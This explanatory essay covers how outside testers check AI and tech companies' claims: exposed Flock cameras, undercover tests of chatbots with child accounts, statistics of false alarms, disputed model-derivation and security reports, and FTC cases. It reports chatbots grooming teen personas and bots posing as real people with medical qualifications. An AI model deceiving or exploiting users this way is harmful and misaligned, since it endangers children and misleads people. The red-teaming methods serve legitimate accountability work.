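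*Security Claims & Facts*, a sheet that Flock Safety gave to a city council, states that the company's platform "has never been hacked". In November 2025, the security researcher Jon Gaines published a paper on flaws in Flock's devices. Flock Safety (2025) replied that anyone exploiting the flaws would need physical access to a device and intimate knowledge of its hardware.

A month later Benn Jordan, a musician and YouTuber, found a weakness that required neither. Jordan and Gaines used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, to find Flock cameras that anyone could open in a browser. These were Condor cameras, which follow people rather than read license plates. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 were streaming live without a password. Their control panels were open too, so a stranger could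 download 30 days of video, change settings and read logs.

The reporter drove to Bakersfield, California, stood in front of two of the cameras, and watched the livestream on a phone while colleagues followed it from hundreds of miles away. Jordan did much the same on a bike path in Georgia. This check showed that the video wasn't old, staged or from someone else's equipment, so readers didn't have to trust the researchers' technical skill.

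Flock told the Dallas Observer that a "limited configuration issue" had affected a "very small number" of devices. In March 2026, its chief information security officer gave a fuller account in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* (Castaldo, 2026). He wrote that a mobile carrier had moved some cameras from a private network to the public one, and that Flock had since added a login to the exposed control panel. He criticized Jordan for not reporting the problem to Flock before publishing. He also maintained that nobody could have controlled the cameras or altered the recordings, and that viewers saw no more than a person standing under the camera would.

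Flock therefore agrees that strangers could watch the cameras. The two sides disagree about what else strangers could do, and outsiders can't settle this now that Flock has closed the security gap. But the comparison with a person standing under the camera is weak. A passerby can't watch the previous month's video, and on one feed 404 Media could make out what a man was watching on his phone.

Even so, Flock's "never been hacked" may be literally true, since there was no password to break. *Has Flock Been Hacked?* (van Pelt, 2026), a critic's reading of a blog post Flock published that January, points out that Flock limited its denial to its cloud systems and "customer data", a term that excludes raw camera footage in Flock's standard contract. A town council told that no one had ever accessed customer data would probably not realize that this left out live video of its playground.

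Flock also hired a security firm, Bishop Fox, to test its products from January to March 2026. Unlike Jordan, these testers could read Flock's source code. *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026) reports that they found 36 issues, including two critical and seven high-severity ones, and that Flock has fixed those nine. The invited testers covered far more ground than the uninvited ones, but one of the fixes supports the outsiders. Flock added a protection to its older cameras that closes a publicly reported flaw, which let someone with a stolen camera get at its stored images. In March Castaldo had dismissed a set of outside findings about one such camera as "all of low severity".

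On August 13, 2026, Flock announced a broader set of changes. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* lists mandatory multi-factor login, a cut in the default storage period from 30 days to seven, and a coordinated program for researchers to report flaws. The last item is odd because Castaldo had written in March that Flock had already run a disclosure program "for many years". Axios's *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* quotes Flock as saying that the changes followed "a year of listening to customers, communities, and civil liberties groups". Much of the public anger was about police misusing the database, so Jordan's findings were at most one of several causes of the changes.

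Outsiders can't log in to that police database, so they have used public records to check claims about it. In June 2025, Flock introduced a filter to keep police in other states from searching Illinois camera data for purposes that Illinois law forbids, such as finding people who had traveled there for abortions. Officers had to enter a reason for each search, and the filter blocked reasons that indicated a forbidden purpose. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, obtained search logs showing that in September 2025 one Oregon police department gave the same vague reason 111 times and a nonsense word 20 times, and Flock's system allowed the searches.

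The ACLU of Maine concluded from this that the tool doesn't work, but the logs support a narrower claim. A filter that relies on officers' stated reasons can't stop an officer who doesn't give the real one. These entries don't show that anyone used that gap to look for an abortion patient.

### Posing as children

Chatbot conversations leave no public record, so testers who want to know how a chatbot treats children have to hold the conversations themselves. ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group, did this with another group, Heat Initiative, on Character.AI, an app where people talk to AI personas. Its adult researchers opened accounts registered to children and spent 50 hours talking to 50 bots. The ages on the accounts ranged from 13 to 17, according to The Center Square's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*. The researchers logged 669 harmful interactions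 and categorized nearly 300 of them as grooming and sexual exploitation.

Registering the accounts as children meant Character.AI couldn't argue that it had mistaken the users for adults. The group's headline figure of one harmful interaction every five minutes needs more caution, because it measures how often these researchers, talking to these bots, saw something they classed as harmful. Children who mostly chat about homework or cartoons would presumably see less, while a lonely teenager who spends hours with one romantic persona might see more.

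Other testers have used smaller versions of the design. A reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, tried several Character.AI bots, including a "doctor" and a "therapist". According to the Bureau's newsletter, The Spark, several implied that they were real people, and some claimed medical qualifications. Companies also test each other this way, with far greater resources. The Decoder reported that Meta had secretly tried thousands of prompts written from a minor's perspective on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI.

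On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Nolan (2025) linked the decision to several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children, while The Spark noted that the Bureau's story had come out a week earlier. The new promise is easier to check than a claim that conversations with teenagers are safe. Testing that claim takes hours and many judgments about what counts as harm, but a single child's account that can still hold open-ended chats would show that the promise had been broken.

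### A failure, a rate or a trend

An undercover test is good evidence that a failure exists, but companies can reply that it reveals little about ordinary use. Meta made this argument after Wall Street Journal reporters posed as 13- to 17-year-olds in hundreds of conversations with its chatbots, and some of the conversations became sexually explicit. A spokesperson called the testing "so manufactured it's hypothetical" and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the chatbots' responses to under-18s over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

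Both sides could be right. At Meta's rate of 0.02%, or one response in 5,000, a tester imitating an ordinary teenager would need about 15,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a sexual one. The Journal's reporters had to steer the conversations to find the failure. But the failure could still matter, since that rate would mean 200 sexual responses for every million sent to minors. Outsiders can't check Meta's figure, because only Meta has all the responses and it decided which ones to count as sexual.

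Jordan's evidence doesn't give a rate either. The 60 exposed cameras are a minimum, and Flock hasn't published how many Condor cameras it has. The rate matters less for a claim about security, because even one open camera above a playground is a serious failure.

Outsiders can estimate a rate only from a representative sample, which is why the random samples of Grok's images are so valuable. Reuters' 82% success rate in its first round applies only to the requests its reporters chose, but it does allow a fair comparison with other chatbots that received the same requests. In *Chatbots encouraged 'teens' to plan shootings in study*, Hart reported on a similar comparison, in which researchers tested ten chatbots with simulated teenagers and only Anthropic's Claude reliably shut down plans for violence.

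Trends are harder to establish because the tester has to repeat the same measurement. Grok's success rate in Reuters' tests fell from 82% to 67% in two weeks, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed something. With so few attempts, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters would have needed about 140 attempts in each round to have a good chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

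Comparing the Grok counts is even more misleading. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found sexualized content in 65% of images in early January, and Fontana and colleagues found it in about 3% of image conversations in February and March. Most of that gap could come from the definitions. The center counted anyone in revealing clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualize a real person that Grok had fulfilled. X's restrictions probably did reduce the number of such images, as Reuters' reporters also observed, but we can't tell by how much from these two percentages. Fontana and colleagues' daily figures are a better guide to what happened afterwards because their method stayed the same. The share was in the low single digits on most days and once rose slightly above 6%. The images were still appearing when the study ended in late March, ten weeks after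 X announced its restrictions.

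## How often are the outside testers wrong?

Nobody knows how often outside testers wrongly accuse AI companies, because nobody has counted the accusations. A proper count would have to include forum posts that got little attention, and someone would need to check each accusation, often without the company's data.

The best-known cases make outside testers look more accurate than they are. People remember Fynn's post about Cursor because Cursor confirmed it, and the complaints about Claude Code because Anthropic traced them to real faults. A company has little reason to answer a baseless complaint, since a denial can spread the story, so people may forget the complaint without anyone showing that it was wrong. Some true accusations are also forgotten, when the company stays silent and the tester can't prove the point.

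### Chance results

Suppose a company claims that its model passes 90% of tasks, and a tester sees it pass 80 out of 100. The company seems to have exaggerated, but the model's score would vary somewhat from one set of 100 tasks to the next. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If the company's 90% also came from 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is

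√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

The gap of 10 points is therefore two standard errors, which statisticians write as z = 2. If the two tests differed only by luck, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in 20. With 400 tasks in each test, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the same gap gives z = 4, which would appear by luck about one time in 16,000.

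The formula treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples. If both sides ran the same tasks, the tester can learn more by comparing the results task by task and repeating each task several times.

In spring 2026, an X post about a benchmark called BridgeBench announced that "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED", meaning that Anthropic had secretly weakened it. According to BeInCrypto, the model's accuracy on a test of how often it makes things up had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. Paul Calcraft, an outside AI researcher, then pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, VentureBeat reported, accuracy had slipped only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and Calcraft attributed most of the larger swing to a single result that nobody had repeated. (His 87.6% doesn't match the 83.3% in the post, so the two presumably calculated accuracy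 differently.)

Claude Code had become worse by then, as Anthropic later confirmed, so the complaint was partly right even though the BridgeBench comparison was poor evidence for it.

Many users can also be sincerely mistaken at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes a theory that some users were getting used to a tool that had once felt magical, so they noticed its flaws more. If so, a thousand people could report a decline in the same month even if the product hadn't changed.

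Large numbers of testers create a problem even when each of them is careful. Suppose 20 people independently test a true claim, each using a standard that wrongly condemns a true claim 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them gets a false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The person with the false alarm has a result to post, while the other 19 probably won't post theirs. The same thing happens when one person tries 20 benchmarks and publishes the worst result. One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there have been many attempts. Dividing the 5% by 20 gives a threshold of 0.25%, which requires a z of about 3, so the result from 100 tasks would fail and the result from 400 would pass. A simpler remedy is to have someone else run a fresh test, which has only a 5% chance of repeating the false alarm.

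The share of published accusations that are wrong depends on how often companies make false claims, as well as on the test method's error rates. Suppose testers check 100 claims with a method that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 10 of the claims are false, the testers will publish eight correct accusations and four or five wrong ones, so more than a third of their accusations will be wrong. If 50 are false, they will publish 40 correct accusations and two or three wrong ones, so about 6% will be wrong.

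### Settings that don't match

Even when the gap between a tester's result and the company's is too large to be chance, it can mislead if they tested different systems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, made this mistake unusually easy. Filters screened every prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

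Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it got 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but got 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Someone who had only the lower score might have accused Anthropic of hiding a weak model, but a biologist who planned to use the API without the fallback would have found that score more useful. Vals AI's overall index only fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who looked only at the average could miss the problem.

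Testers could just as easily overrate or underrate Fable 5 by accident. Claude Code recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who didn't read the logs would have scored the two models as one. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, evaluators who separated them found a pass rate of 22.8% where Fable 5 had worked alone and 17.6% where Opus 4.8 had taken over.

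Test results also depend on more ordinary settings, such as prompt wording, the tools a model can use and the effort level, as the Composer 2.5 and Claude Code cases showed.

### The accusation against Solar Open

On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, publicly accused another Korean company, Upstage, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required them to train their models from scratch, and the project was about to eliminate one team. Ko was an uninvited tester and had an interest in the outcome. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* calls him a competitor's chief executive.

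According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals passing through a model, and reported a similarity of 96.8%. His measure, cosine similarity, treats each list of numbers as an arrow and scores how closely two arrows line up, with 1 meaning they point the same way. But LayerNorm weights are mostly positive numbers of similar size, so the arrows all point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) are in opposite order, yet their cosine similarity is 0.95.

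Upstage answered the next day with a live-streamed briefing for about 70 officials and industry representatives. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that LayerNorm made up only 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% was completely different. That doesn't follow, because comparing LayerNorm weights doesn't test the rest of the model. The training records he disclosed were much better evidence. KoreaTechDesk reported that the errors in them started high and fell gradually, as they do when a model begins with random weights.

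Ko apologized on January 3, saying he had gone public before cross-checking because the model was a matter of national discussion. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, from his company Sionic AI, repeats the comparison after subtracting each list's average, which leaves only the pattern of highs and lows. The similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, while the similarity between GLM and INTELLECT-3, which its makers built from GLM, stayed at about 1.

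The reanalysis also included Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model. Before the correction, Phi's similarity to both Solar and GLM was about 0.99, so almost any pair of models would have produced Ko's original figure. He would have had no basis for his accusation if he had run that comparison first. Sionic AI now holds that LayerNorm weights alone can neither prove nor rule out that one model was derived from another.

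Upstage also denied an allegation that it had taken another model's source code and manipulated the license, but it changed its wording to credit the source of some open-source code accurately.

### Motives and forgeries

People other than rivals can also gain from a damaging report. An investor who has bet against a company's shares can profit from an accusation before anyone refutes it, and a video creator paid by views will earn more from "this AI is a fraud" than from "this AI works about as advertised". These motives don't make a finding false. Anyone could download the two models and check Ko's calculation, for example. A motive matters more when readers have to take the evidence on trust, as they do with leaked documents.

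Over a weekend in early January 2026, a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer alleged that a food delivery app gave its drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who would accept bad ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X. The same hoax would work against an AI developer.

The journalist Casey Newton contacted the Reddit user, who sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and then an 18-page "confidential" paper describing the AI system behind the score. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton admits that the paper, full of charts and formulas, fooled him at first. He grew suspicious when the user could not suggest any colleagues he could talk to. The paper also supported every allegation in the Reddit post, including ones that did not belong in a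 technical document.

Newton uploaded the badge to Gemini, which can detect an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add to images. Gemini's output indicated that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. Newton then asked for the source's name and LinkedIn profile. The source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his account on the messaging app a few hours later. A former ridesharing engineer who read the paper pointed out mistakes in it and told Newton that companies don't put sinister plans in writing like that. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied that the post was about them.

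The watermark check succeeded by luck, since it might have missed a badge made with another company's software. Asking for a name and a second source works against any forger. Newton notes that he would once have found such a document credible largely because it would have taken so long to make, and that AI can now produce one in minutes.

### MeetingTV's lawsuit

Genuine research can also hurt a company that did nothing wrong. On December 30, 2025, the security firm Koi Security published a report on a Chinese hacking operation it called DarkSpectre. The report listed web domains that Koi linked to the operation, including one that belonged to MeetingTV, a US videoconferencing start-up. Security companies use lists like this to decide which sites to block for their customers.

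MeetingTV's founder, Michael Robertson, says that Koi never contacted him before publishing its report and that he learned of it only because other companies had begun blocking his services (Techzine, *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*). Koi removed the domain on February 12, explaining that it had appeared in code Koi analyzed but that there was no evidence linking it to the hackers. Robertson told Axios that getting unblocked was often impossible because there are hundreds of lists (*Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*). By early June, some security companies had lowered their rating of the domain from malicious to medium risk.

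MeetingTV sued Koi in March 2026 and in May added as a defendant Palo Alto Networks, the cybersecurity company that had bought Koi. It alleges that Koi's AI platform, Wings, invented the connection and that nobody checked it properly. Koi's evidence included a browser extension called Twitter X Video Downloader, which MeetingTV says does not exist, according to TechRadar's *The false attributions were the direct product of Koi's unsupervised reliance*. SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations* reported that MeetingTV also claims Koi published during acquisition talks to show off its AI.

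None of this has gone to trial, and Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's filings that AI caused the error. Koi's correction suggests a more ordinary explanation, in which an analyst or a program found the domain in suspicious code and read too much into it. MeetingTV's claim that the report effectively destroyed its business is also unproven. Koi argues there were other reasons to block MeetingTV, including online complaints and a separate warning from the security firm Proofpoint, though Robertson says the Proofpoint dispute ended quickly.

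Koi and Palo Alto also argue that the report never accused MeetingTV of being the hackers and that the law protects this kind of research. Palo Alto's motion to dismiss, quoted in Calcalist's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*, calls the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging". The court had not ruled on the motion when Calcalist reported it in summer 2026. Koi has conceded the most important fact, that it had no evidence connecting MeetingTV's domain to the hackers.

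### Checks on a report

The most useful check is whether the tester has published the data and code. Ko posted his analysis openly, so other researchers could dispute it within days. MeetingTV says it repeatedly asked Koi for technical details and never received them. When the data are private, as with one team's Claude Code logs, the tester can at least publish the counting script, model version, settings and number of attempts.

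A second tester should repeat the work with a different account and, where possible, different tasks, because everyone who reruns a flawed script will get the same wrong answer. Testers should also try the method on cases where they already know the answer, as Sionic AI eventually did with INTELLECT-3 and Phi.

Testers should ask the company for its explanation before they publish. Upstage had training records that answered Ko's main charge, and it produced them in a day. But a company that is asked first can quietly remove the evidence, as Cursor could have done with the label Fynn found. Testers can reduce this risk by saving copies and having someone else witness the result before they contact the company. If the company denies the finding or doesn't reply, that alone shouldn't stop them from publishing.

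Even good testers make mistakes, so it matters whether they correct them. Sionic AI published the numbers showing that its own accusation was wrong. Koi corrected its report after six weeks, but by then other companies had acted on the original. Before it sued, MeetingTV asked Koi to contact those companies as well.

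## Does exposing a false claim lead to correction or punishment?

After an outsider exposes a false claim, the company may correct it, a regulator may act, or nothing may happen. Nobody has counted how often each occurs. Punishments are the easiest to find because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, publishes its complaints and settlements, while nobody keeps a list of exposures that had no consequences. The published cases therefore show how long punishment takes and how much it costs a company, but not how likely it is.

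### Companies that correct themselves

Companies seem to correct a claim fastest when they lose little by doing so. Cursor acknowledged using Kimi within hours of Fynn's post, and Anthropic undid its changes to Claude Code within three weeks of Laurenzo's report. Neither company had to withdraw a product.

The BBC reported that Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, had falsely claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology. Evolv reworded the claim in 2024 to "better reflect the process taken", according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. It changed its broader claims about finding weapons only after a regulator acted.

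### The rule on evidence

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC judges advertising claims by the evidence a company had when it made them. When the agency announced its case against accessiBe, which sells a tool for making websites usable by disabled people, its consumer protection director said, "Overstating a product's AI or other capabilities without adequate evidence is deceptive" (FTC).

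Workado, for example, advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC put the true figure at 53%, according to the law firm Benesch. Under this rule, the FTC could have won without its own figure by showing that Workado had no sound test to support the 98% claim.

The FTC's task is easier than an outside tester's. The tester has to show that a product fails, and the company can blame the result on bad luck or misuse. The FTC can examine the company's own tests, and if there were none, the claim is unlawful however well the product performs.

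Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the FTC holds AI companies to the same standards of honesty as every other industry. He is now the agency's chairman.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay, a subscription service founded by Joshua Browder, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2017, Sam Glover of the legal website Lawyerist began to question its figures for successful parking-ticket appeals. His colleague David Colarusso found that London's public statistics did not appear to support them. Glover chose not to publish an article about the claims, according to the ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*, and a version came out only in 2023.

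On January 24, 2023, Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal in Seattle, posted the results of her test of DoNotPay. She had paid $36 and asked for a defamation letter, a divorce settlement and a small-claims lawsuit. As she recounts in Techdirt's *The World's First Robot Lawyer Isn't A Lawyer*, the site promised the letter in one hour and the settlement in eight, and delivered neither. When she asked to sue, it instantly produced a letter demanding payment under a contract. The letter offered the debtor a payment plan she had never mentioned, and the service hadn't checked whether it was too late to sue.

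Browder soon announced that DoNotPay would drop some of its legal tools, including the two that had failed to deliver. When Tewson checked later that week, DoNotPay had removed only those two, and its site still advertised them. The company then banned her account.

DoNotPay also changed its contract. An archived copy of the terms, made around the time Tewson began a new thread of criticism, lacks a clause that she found there two hours later. The clause required users to promise that each dispute was "an authentic problem" and made them liable for damage from "test disputes" (Techdirt's *AI Lawyer Has A Sad* (2023)). Testers without a real dispute have to invent one, as Tewson did. Browder said in an interview that DoNotPay's systems had banned her for entering fake data, but Above the Law (2023) noted that Tewson disputes much of his account.

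The FTC announced its case in September 2024. Its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check them. It also alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a customized defamation letter at times when it didn't offer one. That fits Tewson's report. Browder had apparently removed the tool but left the advertisement up, which made an exaggerated claim plainly false.

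Techdirt inferred from the timing that Tewson's work had inspired the FTC, which is plausible but unproven. The earliest dated web page in the complaint is from March 13, 2023, seven weeks after her posts, and the complaint covers some of the same features. But the FTC didn't mention her, and it had other possible leads. The State Bar of California had been investigating DoNotPay since November 2021, and subscribers had also complained.

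Techdirt also wrote that the FTC's complaint confirmed "basically everything" Tewson had reported. That was an overstatement, because Tewson suspected that people might be filling in some of the documents by hand, and the FTC did not allege this.

The final order of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC (2025)). DoNotPay may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim. The company admitted nothing. A spokesperson said the case concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago", according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

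Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to add requirements, including independent audits and clear warnings about errors. In replies collected in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the FTC declined because the order already required evidence for future claims. So nobody outside the company has to check that evidence before an advertisement runs. The order is still more reliable than a promise from Browder, who told the State Bar in January 2022 that DoNotPay would stop calling itself a robot lawyer. The company continued to do so.

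### accessiBe

AccessiBe's product, accessWidget, is an "overlay", software that a website's owner adds with one line of code. The company claimed its AI would make any site meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, within 48 hours. Prices started at $490 a year.

Accessibility specialists objected early. Adrian Roselli published a long critique in June 2020 and kept adding to it. (Another overlay company, AudioEye, later sent him a cease-and-desist letter and sued him.) Vice, NBC and The New York Times reported blind users' complaints over the next two years.

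The FTC announced a settlement of *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd* on January 3, 2025, and made it final that April. The agency alleged that accessiBe's accessWidget had failed to fix basic parts of some websites, such as menus, tables and image descriptions. It also alleged that accessiBe had paid for reviews that looked independent, and had sometimes asked reviewers to leave out the word "sponsored".

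Exhibit I of the FTC's complaint against accessiBe is a video in which the company's former chief executive repeats its claims. *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (Roselli, 2025) identifies the video as the executive's reply to Roselli's critique in August 2020. The critique therefore prompted a statement that the FTC later used against the company, but this doesn't show that it prompted the investigation. By October 2022, when the FTC captured another of the complaint's videos, accessiBe had many critics.

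accessiBe denies the allegations. It says they rested largely on outdated information from 2019 to 2022, and that its own experts and outside ones couldn't reproduce many of the errors.

The company paid $1 million, about one week of its reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million. Roselli called the payment a pittance compared with that revenue. One commenter asked the FTC to require a larger payment, and another asked that the settlement reflect the harm to disabled people as well as to buyers. The FTC left the order unchanged (the FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc* (2025)). The order binds only accessiBe, so other overlay companies can keep making similar claims until the FTC pursues them too.

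### Evolv

Evolv advertised that its Express scanner could detect weapons while ignoring phones, keys and laptops. It publicized a report by a sports security center at the University of Southern Mississippi as validation from a "fully independent third party". IPVM, a research group that covers security equipment, requested records from the university, which released the full 52-page report by mistake, according to NBC Chicago. Evolv had published only a 25-page version.

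The full report showed that Express had missed some very small pistols and many knives. IPVM reports a 53% detection rate for knives, while NBC Chicago reports 58%. IPVM also obtained drafts on which Evolv's executives had marked changes. The center replied that Evolv had only given feedback, and that this kind of exercise doesn't validate a product anyway. The BBC reported the findings in 2022. IPVM credits lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union with defending it against legal threats over the story.

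That October, a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Evolv scanner. A year later Evolv disclosed that the FTC was asking about its marketing, and in November 2024 the FTC filed a complaint and a proposed settlement. The agency alleged that Evolv had misrepresented how well Express detected weapons, how often it gave false alarms and how much labor it saved.

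Of the three cases, this one follows the outsiders' findings most closely. The order forbids Evolv from misrepresenting "testing, or the results of any testing", which was the main subject of IPVM's story. But the FTC credited neither IPVM nor the BBC in its announcement, and the stabbing alone might have prompted an investigation.

Evolv paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing. Its interim chief executive told the BBC that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is a generous reading because, as the digital rights group EFF points out, the FTC had also alleged that the distinction between Express as a "weapons detection" system and a metal detector was only marketing.

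The order's main practical remedy let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after they began using them. Presumably the FTC thought those buyers had seen enough of the product to judge it. Evolv estimated that the customers who could cancel brought in about 4% of its recurring revenue (Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*).

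Local reporters covered the doubts about Evolv in May 2023, while the school board in Louisville, Kentucky, was considering a contract. The board approved an $11.7 million deal in a 6-1 vote that July, according to LPM News (2023). The cancellation window had closed on June 30. After the settlement, the district said that nothing had changed.

Cera and Koppelman found other schools just as loyal, though an affiliate of their publisher owned Evolv shares and stood to gain from good news. Records from one Maryland county show more clearly what such schools accept. Over seven months the scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, or about one for every 270 alarms. Emails show that administrators struggled with the false alarms, though the community on balance defended the system. A falsely advertised product can still be useful, and some buyers will keep it once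 they know its limits.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the first such step under the plan, according to Inside Privacy.

In Rytr's case, unlike the three above, the FTC had objected that customers could use the company's AI writing tool to produce fake reviews, not that Rytr had lied about what the tool could do. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, concludes that the agency has retreated from cases about possible misuse but still pursues false claims. The accessiBe order supports this, since the Commission approved it 3-0 after the change of administration.

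Cox Media Group and two partners sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening" that supposedly picked up conversations from people's devices. Gizmodo wrote about the sales pitch in late 2023, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written news. In May 2026 the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and just resold email lists. The three companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000. Reporters could expose the claim from the marketing alone, but showing that it was false took access to the service itself.

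In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Under it, DiResta explains, a wrong answer would not be deceptive in itself, but misrepresenting how often a product gives wrong answers could be. An outsider hoping to interest the FTC would therefore do better to compare the product's error rate with the company's advertised figure than to collect embarrassing replies.

Payments are often small, partly because the FTC can take a long time to obtain money. Without a settlement in the Cox case, it would have needed a final administrative order and then a second lawsuit in federal court, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Some companies also have little money left to collect. Air AI, which the FTC accused of misleading small businesses about earnings and refunds, accepted an $18 million judgment, but its operators will pay only $50,000 (CFO Dive).

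Exaggerated claims can also mislead investors, which may violate securities law. After IPVM's findings, several law firms announced possible suits on behalf of Evolv's shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission began investigating the company in February 2024. Evolv had an accounting scandal later that year, so a penalty from the agency wouldn't necessarily be for its advertising.

State attorneys general can move faster than the FTC. Eleven days after AI Forensics published its count of the images, California's attorney general sent xAI a demand letter about Grok. But a demand letter takes far less preparation than a case, and it doesn't bind the company the way an order does.

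### Time from exposure to result

The table counts from the first prominent exposure to the company's correction or to the FTC's public announcement of a case.

| Product | Exposure | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer 2 | March 2026 | Cursor confirmed its use of Kimi | Hours |
| Claude Code | April 2, 2026 | Anthropic fixed and explained the faults by April 23 | 3 weeks |
| DoNotPay | January 24, 2023 | FTC settlement, September 25, 2024; $193,000 | 20 months |
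| Evolv Express | Fall 2022 | FTC settlement, November 26, 2024; no payment, some schools could cancel | About 2 years |
| Active Listening | Late 2023 | FTC settlement, May 21, 2026; $930,000 | About 2½ years |
| accessWidget | June 29, 2020 | FTC settlement, January 3, 2025; $1 million | 4½ years |

For most of that time, an outsider would have seen nothing happening. When LPM News asked the FTC about Evolv in October 2023, a spokesperson declined to comment, and the public knew of the inquiry only because Evolv had disclosed it to investors. A critic who hears nothing for two years can't tell whether the FTC has ignored the evidence or is building a case, and the company can keep selling in the meantime. Roselli believes that years of complaints and bad press did nothing to slow accessiBe's growth.

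## What do the terms of service forbid, and what happens if a tester breaks them?

A customer who asks a chatbot a few awkward questions and posts the answers rarely breaks its terms of service. The terms mostly restrict testing that gives better evidence, such as automated runs, attempts to defeat a safeguard and, at some companies, any benchmarking. The usual penalty is a closed account. A company could also sue for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no developer had yet sought money or a court order to enforce such terms for its models.

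Which contract applies depends on how the tester accesses the product. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, while a separate business contract covers the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the same split, so a tester who switches from the Claude app to an API key is bound by different rules.

### What the companies forbid

OpenAI forbids users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" (the model's replies). Taken literally, this bans a script that types questions into ChatGPT and saves the answers, but not a person who copies them out by hand. OpenAI also forbids users to bypass its "safety mitigations", which limits how outsiders can test safety claims. A tester who asks a plain question and gets an answer ChatGPT should have refused hasn't bypassed anything, but merely finding a way around a refusal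 is probably a breach.

Anthropic has similar rules and a much vaguer one, which forbids any conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to a "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that could include an accurate but damaging review. Anthropic doesn't seem to read it that way, since it publicly thanked users who had posted reproducible complaints about Claude Code, but the wording leaves the choice to the company.

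Both companies also require accurate information from anyone who opens an account, and Anthropic's users must be at least 18. An adult who posed as a 13-year-old on ChatGPT or Claude, as ParentsTogether Action's researchers did on Character.AI, would therefore break the contract before asking any questions.

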